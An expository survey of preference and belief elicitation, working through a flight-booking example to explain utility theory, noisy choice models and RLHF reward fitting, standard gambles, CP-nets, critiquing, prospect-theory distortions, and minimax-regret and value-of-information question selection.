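# Preference elicitation and model elicitation: how to learn what a person wants or believes

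## What it means to learn what a person believes or wants

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants through questions, ratings, comparisons or examples. Model elicitation means finding out how a person believes a task, a machine or the world works. Both are older than AI assistants. Economists needed to know people's preferences, and software designers needed to know what users thought a program did. Assistants have made both problems common because they act on short instructions that leave out much of what the user means and sometimes rest on a mistake.

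A traveller asks an AI assistant to book a flight and says only "get me a good one". The assistant finds three: a two-stop flight that takes 10 hours 15 minutes and costs $100, a one-stop flight that takes 7 hours 13 minutes and costs $370, and a nonstop flight that takes 4 hours 24 minutes and costs $750. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses these three flights to illustrate a booking test for language models.

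The assistant doesn't know one thing the traveller wants, which is how much money they would trade for an hour saved. If only price and time matter, that number determines the best flight. The $100 flight is best below about $89 an hour, the nonstop is best above about $135, and the $370 flight is best in between. The assistant may also not know something the traveller believes. Perhaps the traveller said "good" while picturing a cheap nonstop flight that the airline dropped last year. Knowing the exact value of an hour would then help little, because the traveller might change the date or take a train on learning that the flight no longer exists. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction with apartments. If no apartment meets both the budget and the commute requirement, more questions about taste won't find one, and somebody has to change a requirement.

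Longer requests reveal more of what a person wants, but not everything. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) paired up online workers for a booking game. One player held a hidden set of preferences and described the flight they wanted, and the other had to choose it. The players wrote 2,568 such messages. Some players just identified a flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), while others tried to list everything they cared about, but even they didn't specify how much of one thing they would give up for another.

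Assistants of this kind are already on the market. Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* describes a trial in which Meta's Muse agent compared a cheaper flight with a tight layover to one that left more time at the beach, and asked which the traveler wanted before booking. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) mentions a law firm's example of a worse outcome, in which an AI concierge booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for someone flying to Naples, Italy. Knowing that person's taste in hotels would not have prevented the mistake. United Airlines has announced a ban on outside agents booking its flights, citing "unintended purchases" among its concerns, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

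A request usually expresses only part of what a person believes and wants. Doyle and Thomason (1999), in *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory*, imagine a man called Aethelred who tells a planning expert that he wants to retire at 60. One reason is that he is uneasy about his health. A good adviser, they write, will explore plans for retiring at 60 but also be willing to challenge the goal. Good news from a doctor could change this goal without changing anything Aethelred values.

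### Preferences and utility

A preference is a comparison, such as a traveller's preference for one flight over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation, which distinguishes it from an opinion about a matter of fact. A preference order collects such comparisons over a whole set of options, and theorists usually require it to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two flights, the traveller finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if the traveller finds the nonstop flight at least as good as the one-stop, and the one-stop at least as good as the two-stop, they also find the nonstop at least as good as the two-stop.

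The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. After three swaps she has her original stamp back and is 30 cents poorer. But people do violate transitivity. Nobody can taste the difference between two cups of coffee that are one grain of sugar apart, so in a chain of a thousand such cups from unsweetened to syrup, a person can be indifferent between each cup and the next but still prefer the first to the last.

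Incomplete preferences matter more for elicitation. A traveller who has never thought about layovers might find a definite preference on reflection. But if they could settle the matter in several ways, or not at all, there is no existing preference for a question to uncover.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. For a finite list of options, such a function exists exactly when the person's preference order is complete and transitive. The order determines only how the numbers rank, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for the three flights represent the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1. Scores can show how much better one flight is than another only if the differences between them are meaningful, as differences in temperature are. Decision theorists get such a scale from choices between lotteries. The classic query is the standard gamble, in which the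 person compares a sure outcome with a lottery between the best and worst outcomes.

Scoring many possible flights one by one would be tedious. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) use the same booking test in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. They describe a flight by four numbers (departure time, duration, stops and price) and a traveller by four weights, one for each number. A flight's utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its weight. Each weight takes one of five values from −1 to 1, which makes 625 combinations, or 624 without the traveller who has no preferences. Researchers who train machines call a function that computes utility this way a reward function when it scores a machine's situations and actions.

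### Beliefs and mental models

People hold some beliefs more strongly than others. The traveller may be nearly certain that the airport has a train station, fairly confident that a nonstop flight exists, and doubtful that it leaves on Sundays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these strengths degrees of belief, or credences. A subjective probability expresses a degree of belief as a number between zero and one. The assistant can hold subjective probabilities too, including some about the traveller.

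Most choices that matter depend on both what a person believes and what they want. Choosing between two sweets may depend only on which one the person likes more, but choosing a university course also depends on what the student expects it to lead to. Someone who turns down the $370 flight may hate changing planes, or may expect to miss the connection.

A single probability captures little of what a person thinks about something complicated, such as an airline's booking system. Researchers use the term "mental model" for a person's own picture of how something works, which they use to predict and plan. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a National Academies report on what users know about software, defines a user's model of a system as an understanding of what the system contains, how it works and why it works that way. People can "run" such a model by trying an action in their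 head before taking it. The report distinguishes this from knowing a sequence of steps by rote, which lets a user repeat a task but not work out a new one or explain an unexpected result. Our traveller's model might include the belief that the assistant can cancel any booking within a day. If that is wrong, saying "get me a good one" was riskier than the traveller thought.

### Learning from choices

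Bayes' rule is a method for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. Each hypothesis about the traveller starts with a probability, called the prior. The likelihood is how probable the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

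Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses, that the traveller values an hour at $50 or at $150, and thinks them equally probable. It then learns which of the same three flights the traveller took on an earlier trip. If people always took their best option, the $50 traveller would have taken the $100 flight and the $150 traveller the nonstop. A record of the $370 flight would have probability zero under both hypotheses, so the rule would have no nonzero probabilities to rescale.

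People do slip, though, and they care about things the assistant has left out. So researchers commonly adopt a noisy choice model, the assumption that people usually pick the better option and err more often when options are close in value. In its standard form, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(β × u(i)) / (the sum of exp(β × u(j)) over every option j)

so it is proportional to exp(β × u(i)), where u(i) is the utility of option i. The number β, or beta, sets how consistent the person is. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best option. The formula has many names. Writers on AI mostly call it Boltzmann rationality, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists "multinomial logit" and, for choices between two options, "Bradley-Terry".

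Now measure utility in hundreds of dollars, as minus the fare and minus the value of the hours spent, and set β to 1. The earlier booking then counts as evidence like this:

| Flight taken before | Probability if an hour is worth $50 | Probability if an hour is worth $150 | Posterior for $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100, two stops | 75% | 6% | 7% |
| $370, one stop | 23% | 37% | 62% |
| $750, nonstop | 2% | 57% | 96% |

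Booking the nonstop leaves little doubt about what the traveller wants, while booking the $370 flight hardly changes the posterior. How much a booking reveals depends on β, however. At β = 5, the same $370 booking would raise the posterior from 62% to 98%, because a $50 traveller would then almost never pay so much more than the cheapest fare. An assistant that overestimates people's consistency therefore infers too much from one purchase. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from both theory and experiments, that overestimating β is particularly harmful when inferring what people want.

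This formula can be derived in several ways. One derivation assumes that people perceive each option's utility with a random error and choose whichever looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, their choices follow the formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it by assuming only that a person settles for a good enough option. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) shows that the formula is the only consistent one under certain axioms. The most debatable axiom is that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what other options are available. The paper gives a counterexample with eleven equally good answers, ten of which are different wordings of the same answer. The formula gives that answer a ten in eleven chance of being chosen. A booking site that lists one flight under ten partner airlines' flight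 numbers would create the same problem.

Under this formula, choices reveal only differences in utility, because adding a $30 tax to every fare leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Doubling every utility and halving β also leaves them unchanged, so an assistant cannot tell from choices alone whether a traveller has strong preferences but chooses carelessly or has weak preferences but chooses carefully.

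A more serious complaint is that human error is partly systematic. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noisy rationality cannot account for all the ways in which people fail to act optimally. The 2022 work on rationality levels found that a fitted β approximates many known biases well enough to improve inference. These claims are compatible, because a lower β makes the assistant suitably unsure about a biased traveller but doesn't show which way the traveller errs.

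Qiu and colleagues measured how well an assistant can learn preferences from choices alone, using simulated travellers who always chose their best flight. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the traveller preferred. An assistant that applied Bayes' rule exactly, starting with all 624 possible travellers equally probable, predicted choices among new flights with 58% accuracy after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. People who played the assistant improved from 39% to 47%, and the language models, which date from 2024 and 2025, ended between 37% and 58%. No method can beat 81% in this setup, so even after five error-free choices from a very simple traveller, about one recommendation in five would still be wrong.

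Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models to imitate the exact assistant, including its early mistakes, and these models reached 68% to 76%. Models trained on the correct answers instead reached only 53% to 62%. Tsvilodub and colleagues could read estimates of the traveller's weights from the middle layers of such models, and the estimates were more accurate in the model that had learned from the exact assistant. Apparently the assistant's well-judged guesses contain information about how unsure to be, which the correct answers alone do not.

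Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs, also uses the noisy choice model. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model that gives higher scores to the kind of output people tend to prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that pairwise comparisons reveal only differences in reward here too. Developers normally treat β as a single fixed number. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it so that judgements more likely to reflect a bias count for less.

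### Preferences as a subject for AI

All of this assumes that someone has chosen a form for the preferences and a way to get them. In their 2008 AI Magazine editorial, *Preference Handling for Artificial Intelligence*, Judy Goldsmith and Ulrich Junker asked which preference models AI should use, how to represent them, how to obtain them and how to reason with them. For the flight, that means deciding whether the assistant needs numbers or only a ranking, choosing whether to store the result as a few weights or a long list, getting this information from the traveller, and searching thousands of itineraries for the best one.

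Goldsmith and Junker give the example of searching for a textbook. Strict filters work badly here because tight ones can exclude every book and loose ones can leave hundreds, whereas preferences can rank whatever is available. They also remarked that eliciting factored utilities, which are utility functions built from separate pieces that each cover a few features, is a major bottleneck. Two of the issue's eight articles have "elicitation" in their titles.

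Researchers have four main ways around that bottleneck. They ask direct questions about outcomes, ask people what they believe about a system or the world, infer beliefs and wants from behaviour, or have a language model interview the user. They disagree about whether people have stable preferences to report or construct them while answering, and about whether it is possible to distinguish a person's beliefs from their wants by observing behaviour. They also disagree about whether an assistant must interpret a request in light of the user's beliefs, and when it should ask before it acts.

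## Measuring preferences with direct questions

Decision analysts advise people on hard choices, such as whether to have an operation, and they usually start by asking the client questions. They justify trusting the answers with a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If a person's choices between lotteries satisfy a few axioms, that person has a utility function, and an analyst can measure it to any precision if the client is willing to answer enough questions.

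### The axioms and the standard gamble

A lottery here is any option with an uncertain result, such as an itinerary with a 90% chance of making the connection. The theorem requires preferences over lotteries to be complete and transitive and to satisfy two axioms about probability.

Continuity requires that if the traveller prefers flight A to flight B and flight B to flight C, there is some probability p at which they are indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A traveller who always chose the option with the higher chance of A, however small the difference, and considered B only to break ties would have no such p.

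Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option does not reverse a preference between them. If the traveller prefers the nonstop flight to the one-stop, they should still prefer it when a strike has a 10% chance of cancelling whichever one they book. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* (Hines, 2011) also lists the condition that only the final probabilities matter. Two coin tosses should be worth the same as a single draw that gives the same four results with the same probabilities.

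A person who satisfies these axioms prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Only the zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so the analyst can assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The person's choices then determine the utility of every other outcome.

Take the $370 one-stop flight from the booking example and call it flight C. Combining the features of the three flights on offer, the best imaginable flight is a nonstop at $100 and the worst is a two-stop at $750. The standard gamble then compares flight C with a lottery that gives the best flight with probability p and otherwise the worst. At p = 0.9 the traveller takes the lottery, and at p = 0.3 they take flight C. If they are indifferent at p = 0.6, the two options have the same expected utility, so

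u(C) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Few people can name such a probability outright. *2534 Lecture 3* (Boutilier, 2014), a set of course slides on utility elicitation, describes an easier version in which the analyst sets p and the person only says which option they prefer. Choosing flight C over a 50% lottery shows that C's utility is above 0.5. If each new p halves the range of possible utilities, ten consistent answers locate C's utility to within a thousandth.

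People sometimes face such gambles in everyday life. Hines mentions a university bookstore where students can sell a used book for $30 now or leave it on consignment for a higher price. If a student expects consignment to give a 70% chance of $80 and otherwise nothing, but still takes the $30, then their utility for $30 is above 0.7 on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $80 has utility 1.

The probability a traveller names depends on their attitude to risk as well as how much they like the flight. Two travellers may agree about how pleasant flight C is and still name different probabilities because one of them hates risk. An analyst wants to capture this difference when the decision itself is risky, as with a tight connection. If the traveller is choosing among three flights whose outcomes are certain, a ranking is enough.

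### Options with many features

Asking ten questions per flight is manageable for three flights but not for every flight an airline might sell. If a flight has ten features, such as fare, duration and number of stops, and each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible flights. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) conclude in *CP-nets* that assessing every outcome directly is usually infeasible, and that a person's preferences can be described concisely only if they have enough structure.

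The simplest such structure is additive utility, a weighted sum like the one in the booking test. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set it out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Each value of a feature has a score between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to one:

u(flight) = w₁ × v₁(fare) + w₂ × v₂(duration) + …

If only fare and duration matter, the traveller might give flight C's $370 fare a score of 0.7 and its duration of 7 hours 13 minutes a score of 0.5. With equal weights, the flight again has a utility of 0.6.

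An analyst can measure the scores with small gambles that vary only one feature. In Hines's example, a traveller from Toronto to Munich chooses between a trip of exactly 10 hours and a lottery between 8 hours and 24, while the fare and what happens to the luggage stay the same. Measuring the weights requires questions about whole flights. The $100 two-stop flight combines the best fare with the worst duration, so its utility equals the weight on fare. If the traveller is indifferent between that flight and a 50% chance of the best one, the weight is 0.5. For ten features with five values each, an analyst who knows the best and worst value of every feature needs 39 numbers (three middle scores per feature and nine weights) instead of nearly ten million.

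A weight has meaning only for a particular range of values. In the Munich example, the fare has a weight of 0.8 and the luggage a weight of 0.05, so the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive fare matters sixteen times as much as whether the bags arrive. If the fares differed by only $20, the same traveller would put far less weight on them. An assistant that asks how important price is on a scale of one to ten, without mentioning any prices, therefore cannot interpret the answer.

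The additivity assumption can also be false, and an analyst can test it by offering a traveller a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives either the $100 nonstop or the $750 two-stop, and the second gives either the $100 two-stop or the $750 nonstop. Both tosses give an even chance of each fare and each duration, so a traveller with additive utility is indifferent between them. A traveller who dreads paying $750 for ten hours of travel would take the second toss, and no scores and weights can represent that preference. Boutilier sketches a proof that a person's utility is additive exactly when they are indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same odds for each feature.

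Generalised additive utility relaxes the assumption by scoring small, possibly overlapping groups of features together. In an example from the same slides, a car buyer scores colour together with the number of doors. A red two-door car scores 1, a blue four-door 0.9, a red four-door 0.6 and a blue two-door 0.4. The buyer prefers red on a two-door car but blue on a four-door one, so colour cannot be scored separately. The buyer also scores power together with doors, and a two-door car with 280 horsepower scores 0.65. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on the two groups, a red two-door car with 280 horsepower has a utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.79.

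Because doors appear in both groups, an analyst could move points from one table to the other without changing any car's total, so the buyer cannot score a group in isolation. Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier, who described these methods in AI Magazine's 2008 issue on preferences, showed that the analyst only needs to hold constant the features that share a group with the ones being asked about. An analyst who fixes the power at 280 horsepower can ask about colour and doors without describing the rest of the car. If the ten features of a flight formed a chain of nine overlapping pairs, the tables would have 225 entries, so the interview would be long but feasible.

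Many people would rather not supply numbers. Boutilier and colleagues designed conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, for statements such as "I prefer a hardcover if the book is a gift and a paperback if it is for me". For each feature, the person names the other features that affect their preference about it, then ranks the feature's values for each combination of the other features' values. Each ranking applies "all else being equal", so it compares only outcomes that are otherwise identical. In the paper's dinner example, the diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. These three statements rank all four dinners from best to worst: fish soup with white wine, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white.

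Such statements are easy to make, but they do not settle trade-offs. Our traveller prefers a lower fare and a shorter journey, in each case all else being equal. These preferences make a $100 nonstop the best option and a $750 two-stop the worst, but the airline sells neither. They do not rank the three real flights, because any two of them differ in both fare and duration. CP-nets suit problems in which the favourite combination is usually available, such as choosing the parts of a computer.

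Market researchers often use conjoint analysis, in which they show people whole products with features that vary in a planned way, ask them to rate, rank or choose, and estimate the value of each feature statistically. Suppose a traveller gives 10 points to a four-hour flight at $100, 7 to a four-hour flight at $400, 6 to a ten-hour flight at $100 and 3 to a ten-hour flight at $400. The extra $300 lowers the rating by three points, and the extra six hours lower it by four. If the rating falls at a constant rate with price, avoiding those six hours is worth $400 to this traveller, or about $67 an hour, although the traveller never had to state a trade-off. Researchers plan the variation because faster flights usually cost more in ordinary purchase records, which makes the effects of price and duration hard to separate. When there are many features, researchers assume that utility is additive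 or close to it, which lets them show only a fraction of the combinations.

### What each kind of question reveals

Questions differ in how much work they demand and how much an analyst can infer from the answer.

| Question | What the person does | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores one flight out of ten | A rough strength of preference, on a personal scale |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two flights | Which of two utilities is higher |
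| Choice from a list | Picks the best of several flights | That one utility is at least as high as each of the others |
| Ranking | Puts several flights in order | The order of every pair among them |
| Yes/no gamble | Picks a flight or a lottery | An upper or lower limit on one utility |
| Exact gamble | Names the probability that makes them indifferent | One utility |
| Critique | Objects to an example | A feature that matters, and which way to change it |

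Ranking five flights gives more information than picking the best one, because it identifies one of 120 possible orders rather than one of five flights. But the bottom of a ranking seldom affects what anybody buys. A single comparison can be very informative if the assistant chooses the pair well. For example, a traveller who prefers the $370 flight to the $100 one reveals that they value an hour at more than about $89.

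Asking for the rate directly would be more efficient still. Hines points out that a preference for car A over car B implies nothing about car C, whereas a buyer who values an extra five kilometres per litre at $500 has given a rule for comparing many cars. But people find such rates hard to state. Boutilier describes companies that buy supplies through large auctions and care about more than cost. A buyer may feel that one supplier, Joe, is getting too much business but be unable to say what a 1% reduction in Joe's share is worth. So buyers impose a limit, rerun the auction and look at the new total cost, often hundreds of times. In the slides' example, the total rises from $57,500 to $62,000, and the buyer only has to decide whether giving Joe less business is worth $4,500.

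Example critiquing is a more systematic way of doing the same thing. The system shows a few products, the user objects to something ("I would like something cheaper"), and the system revises its suggestions. Pu and Chen (2008) argue for this method in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, saying that people do not notice all their preferences until a product violates them. A traveller may not think to mention layover airports until the system proposes changing planes somewhere they dislike. People also settle too early on one way to get what they want. Someone who needs luggage space may ask for a minivan and never see a suitable station wagon. In an earlier study by the same researchers, every user changed at least one initial preference during the search.

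How many examples to show depends on how wrong the system's model might be. Pu and Chen give a formula for preferences that the system represents as numerical penalties. If each penalty may be off by a fraction ε in either direction and the user has stated d preferences, the system can guarantee that the user's real favourite is on the screen by showing the top

t = ((1 + ε) / (1 − ε))ᵈ

products. With errors of up to 20%, five preferences call for eight products and ten preferences call for 58. The size of the catalogue makes no difference.

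The guarantee does not cover preferences the user hasn't mentioned yet. Pu and Chen therefore recommend adding some products that would become the best match if the user stated one more preference. Extreme examples work less well, because a camera with four times the resolution, weight and price may discourage a user from asking for better resolution. Pu and Chen tested their suggestions with 63 users of a public website and with 40 volunteers in two groups. In both studies, people who saw the suggestions stated more preferences and made more accurate decisions.

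A critique can also cover several features at once, such as more storage with less zoom. In one trial, shoppers who frequently used these compound critiques needed 6 rounds to find a product instead of 29. But the shoppers chose how often to use them, so part of the gap may reflect whether the critiques on offer suited them. Chen and Pu, in *Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems*, compared two ways of generating compound critiques in a study with 44 users. Critiques that took account of the user's stated preferences saved time and effort compared with critiques that reflected only common patterns in the catalogue.

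### When people depart from expected utility

Measuring utility with gambles assumes that people treat probabilities as the axioms require, but often they don't. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, and 80% of them took the $3,000. They also offered them a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000, and 65% took the chance of $4,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so independence requires the same choice both times. At least 45% of the participants must have switched. If $0 has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that u($3,000) is more than 0.8 × u($4,000) and the second implies that it is less, so no utility function fits both.

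Cumulative prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, explains the switch by assuming that people distort probabilities. They give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. Hines and Larson (2010), in *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, use a weighting function from the earlier literature:

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

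Under this function, a 60% chance has a weight of about 0.47. If the traveller weights probabilities this way, their indifference at p = 0.6 means that flight C has a utility of about 0.47, so an assistant that records 0.6 has overestimated it.

The mistake is harmless in a choice between flights that are certain if the assistant measured each one with its own gamble, because w rises with p and the flights stay in the right order. It can do harm when an option is risky. Suppose the alternative to flight C is a booking with a 55% chance of the best flight and a 45% chance of the worst. The assistant compares 0.6 for flight C with 0.55 for the risky booking and books flight C, although the risky booking was better by about 0.08 on the traveller's true utilities.

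Calling that a loss assumes that an adviser should maximise people's expected utility even though they answer as prospect theory describes. Hines states this assumption explicitly. The traveller would also underweight the 55% chance, treating it as about 0.45, and would have picked flight C without help. Someone who considers the traveller's dislike of uncertainty a legitimate part of what they want could reply that the assistant booked the right flight.

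Hines and Larson simulated a user who weights probabilities in this way. A simulated adviser asked standard-gamble questions until it could apparently guarantee a regret, or lost utility, of no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee held in 68.5% of runs. Regret exceeded the guaranteed limit by up to 0.1 in 19% of runs, by between 0.1 and 0.15 in 8.5%, and by more than 0.15 in 4%. The researchers chose a decision in which distortion matters a lot (a 95% chance of a middling prize against an 85% chance of the top one), so these rates should not be expected in everyday use. Hines later searched a wider grid of risky choices and found that 44% of the pairs could go wrong for some combination of utilities and weights. The worst error was 0.215 when the weighting stayed within one standard deviation of the average and 0.444 when it stayed within three.

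If an adviser measures a person's weighting function in one setting and corrects for it, the correction may fail in another. According to Hines, people distort probabilities more in medical choices than in choices about money, and the function above explains only 39% of the variation in how people depart from neutral weighting.

Hines and Larson's solution is to ask questions in which the distortion cancels out. The adviser first finds a probability p* that carries half the weight of 1 − p*. This is one third for someone who takes probabilities at face value and about 24% for the simulated user. The adviser then asks the person to name a prize v such that a p* chance of, say, $80 is as good as a 1 − p* chance of v, where either gamble pays nothing if it loses. The second chance has twice the weight, so v must have half the utility of $80. In later questions, the adviser uses the same method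 to find a prize whose utility is midway between those of any two prizes with known utilities.

To find p*, the adviser needs a prize that is better than the best outcome by as much as the best outcome is better than the worst. The adviser then searches for the p at which a p chance of this larger prize is as good as a 1 − p chance of the best outcome. When the outcomes are sums of money, there is always a larger prize, but it is hard to name a flight that would be twice as good as a cheap nonstop.

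In simulations with eight prizes and 27 risky options, the user's actual regret began between 0.05 and 0.1 and typically fell to about 0.01 by the fifth question. That count excludes the questions needed to find p*, which took another 14 on average. For simulated users who followed expected utility exactly, the new questions also reduced worst-case regret faster than standard gambles did. However, comparing the methods question by question favors the new one, because the person has to name an amount instead of answering yes or no. Hines suggests splitting each question into several yes/no questions, which would reduce the advantage.

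All of these users were programs that answered without error. Hines and Larson acknowledge that people may be unable to compare such lotteries accurately enough. People's answers can also change with the wording of a question, and correcting for probability weighting does not remove this effect.

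## Choosing which question to ask next

An adviser rarely needs to know a person's whole utility function. For the three flights in the booking example, the assistant only needs to know which of three ranges the traveller's value of an hour falls into, and two comparisons are enough to find out. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, argue that such partial knowledge is usually enough. Preferences about flights that nobody sells don't directly affect the booking, and neither do fine distinctions among flights that are certainly worse than another one. Even a question that could improve the booking may not improve it enough to justify the traveller's time.

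On this view, a system should choose each question for its effect on the decision. To do so, it needs a way to make decisions with a partly known utility function. Minimax regret requires only limits on what the function could be, whereas the expected value of information also requires probabilities.

### Minimax regret

Suppose a travel site gives every flight two scores between 0 and 1, one for cheapness and one for speed, and the traveller's utility is

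u = w × cheapness + (1 − w) × speed

The assistant has learned from earlier answers that w, the weight on cheapness, is between 0.3 and 0.9. Three flights are on sale, each scored on cheapness and then speed. Flight A is the cheapest and slowest, with scores of (1, 0), flight B is the fastest and most expensive, with (0, 1), and flight C has (0.6, 0.6). So A's utility is w, B's is 1 − w, and C's is 0.6 whatever w is.

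Regret is the utility lost by taking one option when another would have been better. If w is 0.9, A is worth 0.9, so booking C has a regret of 0.3. An option's maximum regret is its largest regret over all the values of w that are still possible. In this example the maximum always occurs at one end of the range:

| Flight | Regret if w = 0.3 | Regret if w = 0.9 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
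| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The minimax regret rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is C. If the assistant books C, the traveller loses at most 0.3, regardless of which values of w are likely.

If a possible loss of 0.3 is too much, the assistant can ask whether the traveller prefers A to C. If the answer is yes, w is above 0.6 and A is certainly the best flight. If the answer is no, w is at most 0.6. The assistant would still book C, but its maximum regret would be only 0.1, the loss if w is 0.3 and B would have been better. Asking the traveller to choose between B and C would be less useful. If they chose C, w could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, and the lowest maximum regret the assistant could achieve would be 0.2, by booking A.

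Minimax regret has well-known faults as a general decision rule. One is that an option nobody would choose can affect the choice between two others. If the lower limit on w were 0.32 instead of 0.3, the rule would still select C. But if B then sold out, A's maximum regret would fall from 0.36 to 0.28, below C's 0.3, and the assistant would switch from C to A. Critics also consider the rule too cautious. C's maximum regret of 0.3 comes entirely from the possibility that w is 0.9, and it would be the same even if only one traveller in a thousand cared that much about price.

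Boutilier and colleagues reply that it is often hard to find reasonable probabilities for the utility functions of a wide range of users, while limits are easier to obtain. They add that a recommendation that is good on average is little comfort to a user for whom it turns out badly. Some companies that bought supplies through automated auctions complained about this and wanted a guaranteed limit on the savings they might be missing, even if they were unlikely to miss any. The rule's caution also matters less if a few questions can bring the maximum regret close to zero, which researchers can test.

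### How many questions it takes

*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) compares three ways of choosing the next standard gamble, using simulated users whose answers gradually narrow the limits on each outcome's utility.

The most cautious method was to pick the question whose less helpful answer would reduce maximum regret the most. This often gets stuck, because every question may have one answer that leaves maximum regret unchanged. Averaging the improvements from "yes" and "no" avoids that problem, but the best average can belong to a question at the very edge of the possible range, where the useful answer cannot occur. The system then learns nothing and picks the same question again. The method that worked weighted each answer's improvement by its probability, treating all utilities within the current limits as equally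 likely. Wang and Boutilier proved that this expected-improvement method never gets stuck while any regret remains. The probabilities influence only the choice of questions, so if they are wrong, the user may face extra questions but the guarantee still holds.

One test involved a bidder in simultaneous auctions for three goods, with 27 possible combinations of bids and eight possible results. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the expected-improvement method brought the average guaranteed limit on regret below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. Users' actual regret would have been below 0.1 after only five questions and near zero by the twentieth. Actual regret is typically lower than the guaranteed limit, because the limit must hold for the least favourable utility function still possible. The averaging method had reached only 0.18 after 40 questions, worse than asking at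 random. The most cautious method stalled within five questions in every run, with an average guarantee of 0.8.

Wang and Boutilier also simulated a traveller choosing among 20 flights from Toronto to San Francisco. The 64 possible outcomes combined arrival delays, missed connections, ground travel times and lost hotel rooms. Choosing questions by expected improvement again easily outperformed choosing them at random. When the simulated travellers had similar tastes and the system started with a rough estimate of those tastes, it found the best flight within four questions every time.

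Boutilier and colleagues took on larger problems, including a car rental problem with 150 unknown utility parameters. They used the generalised additive utilities described earlier, and each question asked whether one parameter was above the midpoint of its possible range. An obvious strategy is to ask about the parameter with the widest range. This is guaranteed to halve the limit on regret, but in the worst case it takes as many questions as there are parameters, here 150. The strategy did poorly in the tests because it asked about combinations of features that no available car had.

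Their "current solution" strategy considers only two products, the one the system would recommend now and the one whose utility could exceed that product's by the most. In the flight example these are C and A. The system asks about the most uncertain parameter belonging to either product. In a car-rental problem with 45 simulated customers, this reduced average maximum regret from 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2% after 80 questions, and almost to zero after 160. In a house-buying problem, maximum regret fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Computing each car-rental question exactly took 83 seconds, but stopping after five seconds produced questions that were virtually as good. A faster strategy, which considers the product with the highest possible utility and the one with the highest guaranteed utility, took a tenth of a second and did almost as well.

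Eighty questions is far too many for someone renting a car, as the researchers more or less concede, though it may be acceptable for an expensive industrial purchase. Real customers also make mistakes, which the simulated ones never did, and the method cannot recover from them because every answer permanently rules out part of the range. If a traveller with a w of 0.9 said by mistake that they preferred C to A, the assistant would book C and report a regret of at most 0.1 when it was actually 0.3.

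### Expected value of information

A system that has probabilities for the possible utility functions can allow for mistakes and can also say how much a question is worth. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, proposed treating each new person as a random draw from a population of people whose utilities researchers have already measured. The system recommends the option with the highest expected utility, averaging over everything it does not yet know about this person. The expected value of information (EVOI) of a question is the average improvement in the decision that an answer would bring, before the cost of asking:

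EVOI = (the sum over answers r of P(r) × the best expected utility after r) − (the best expected utility now)

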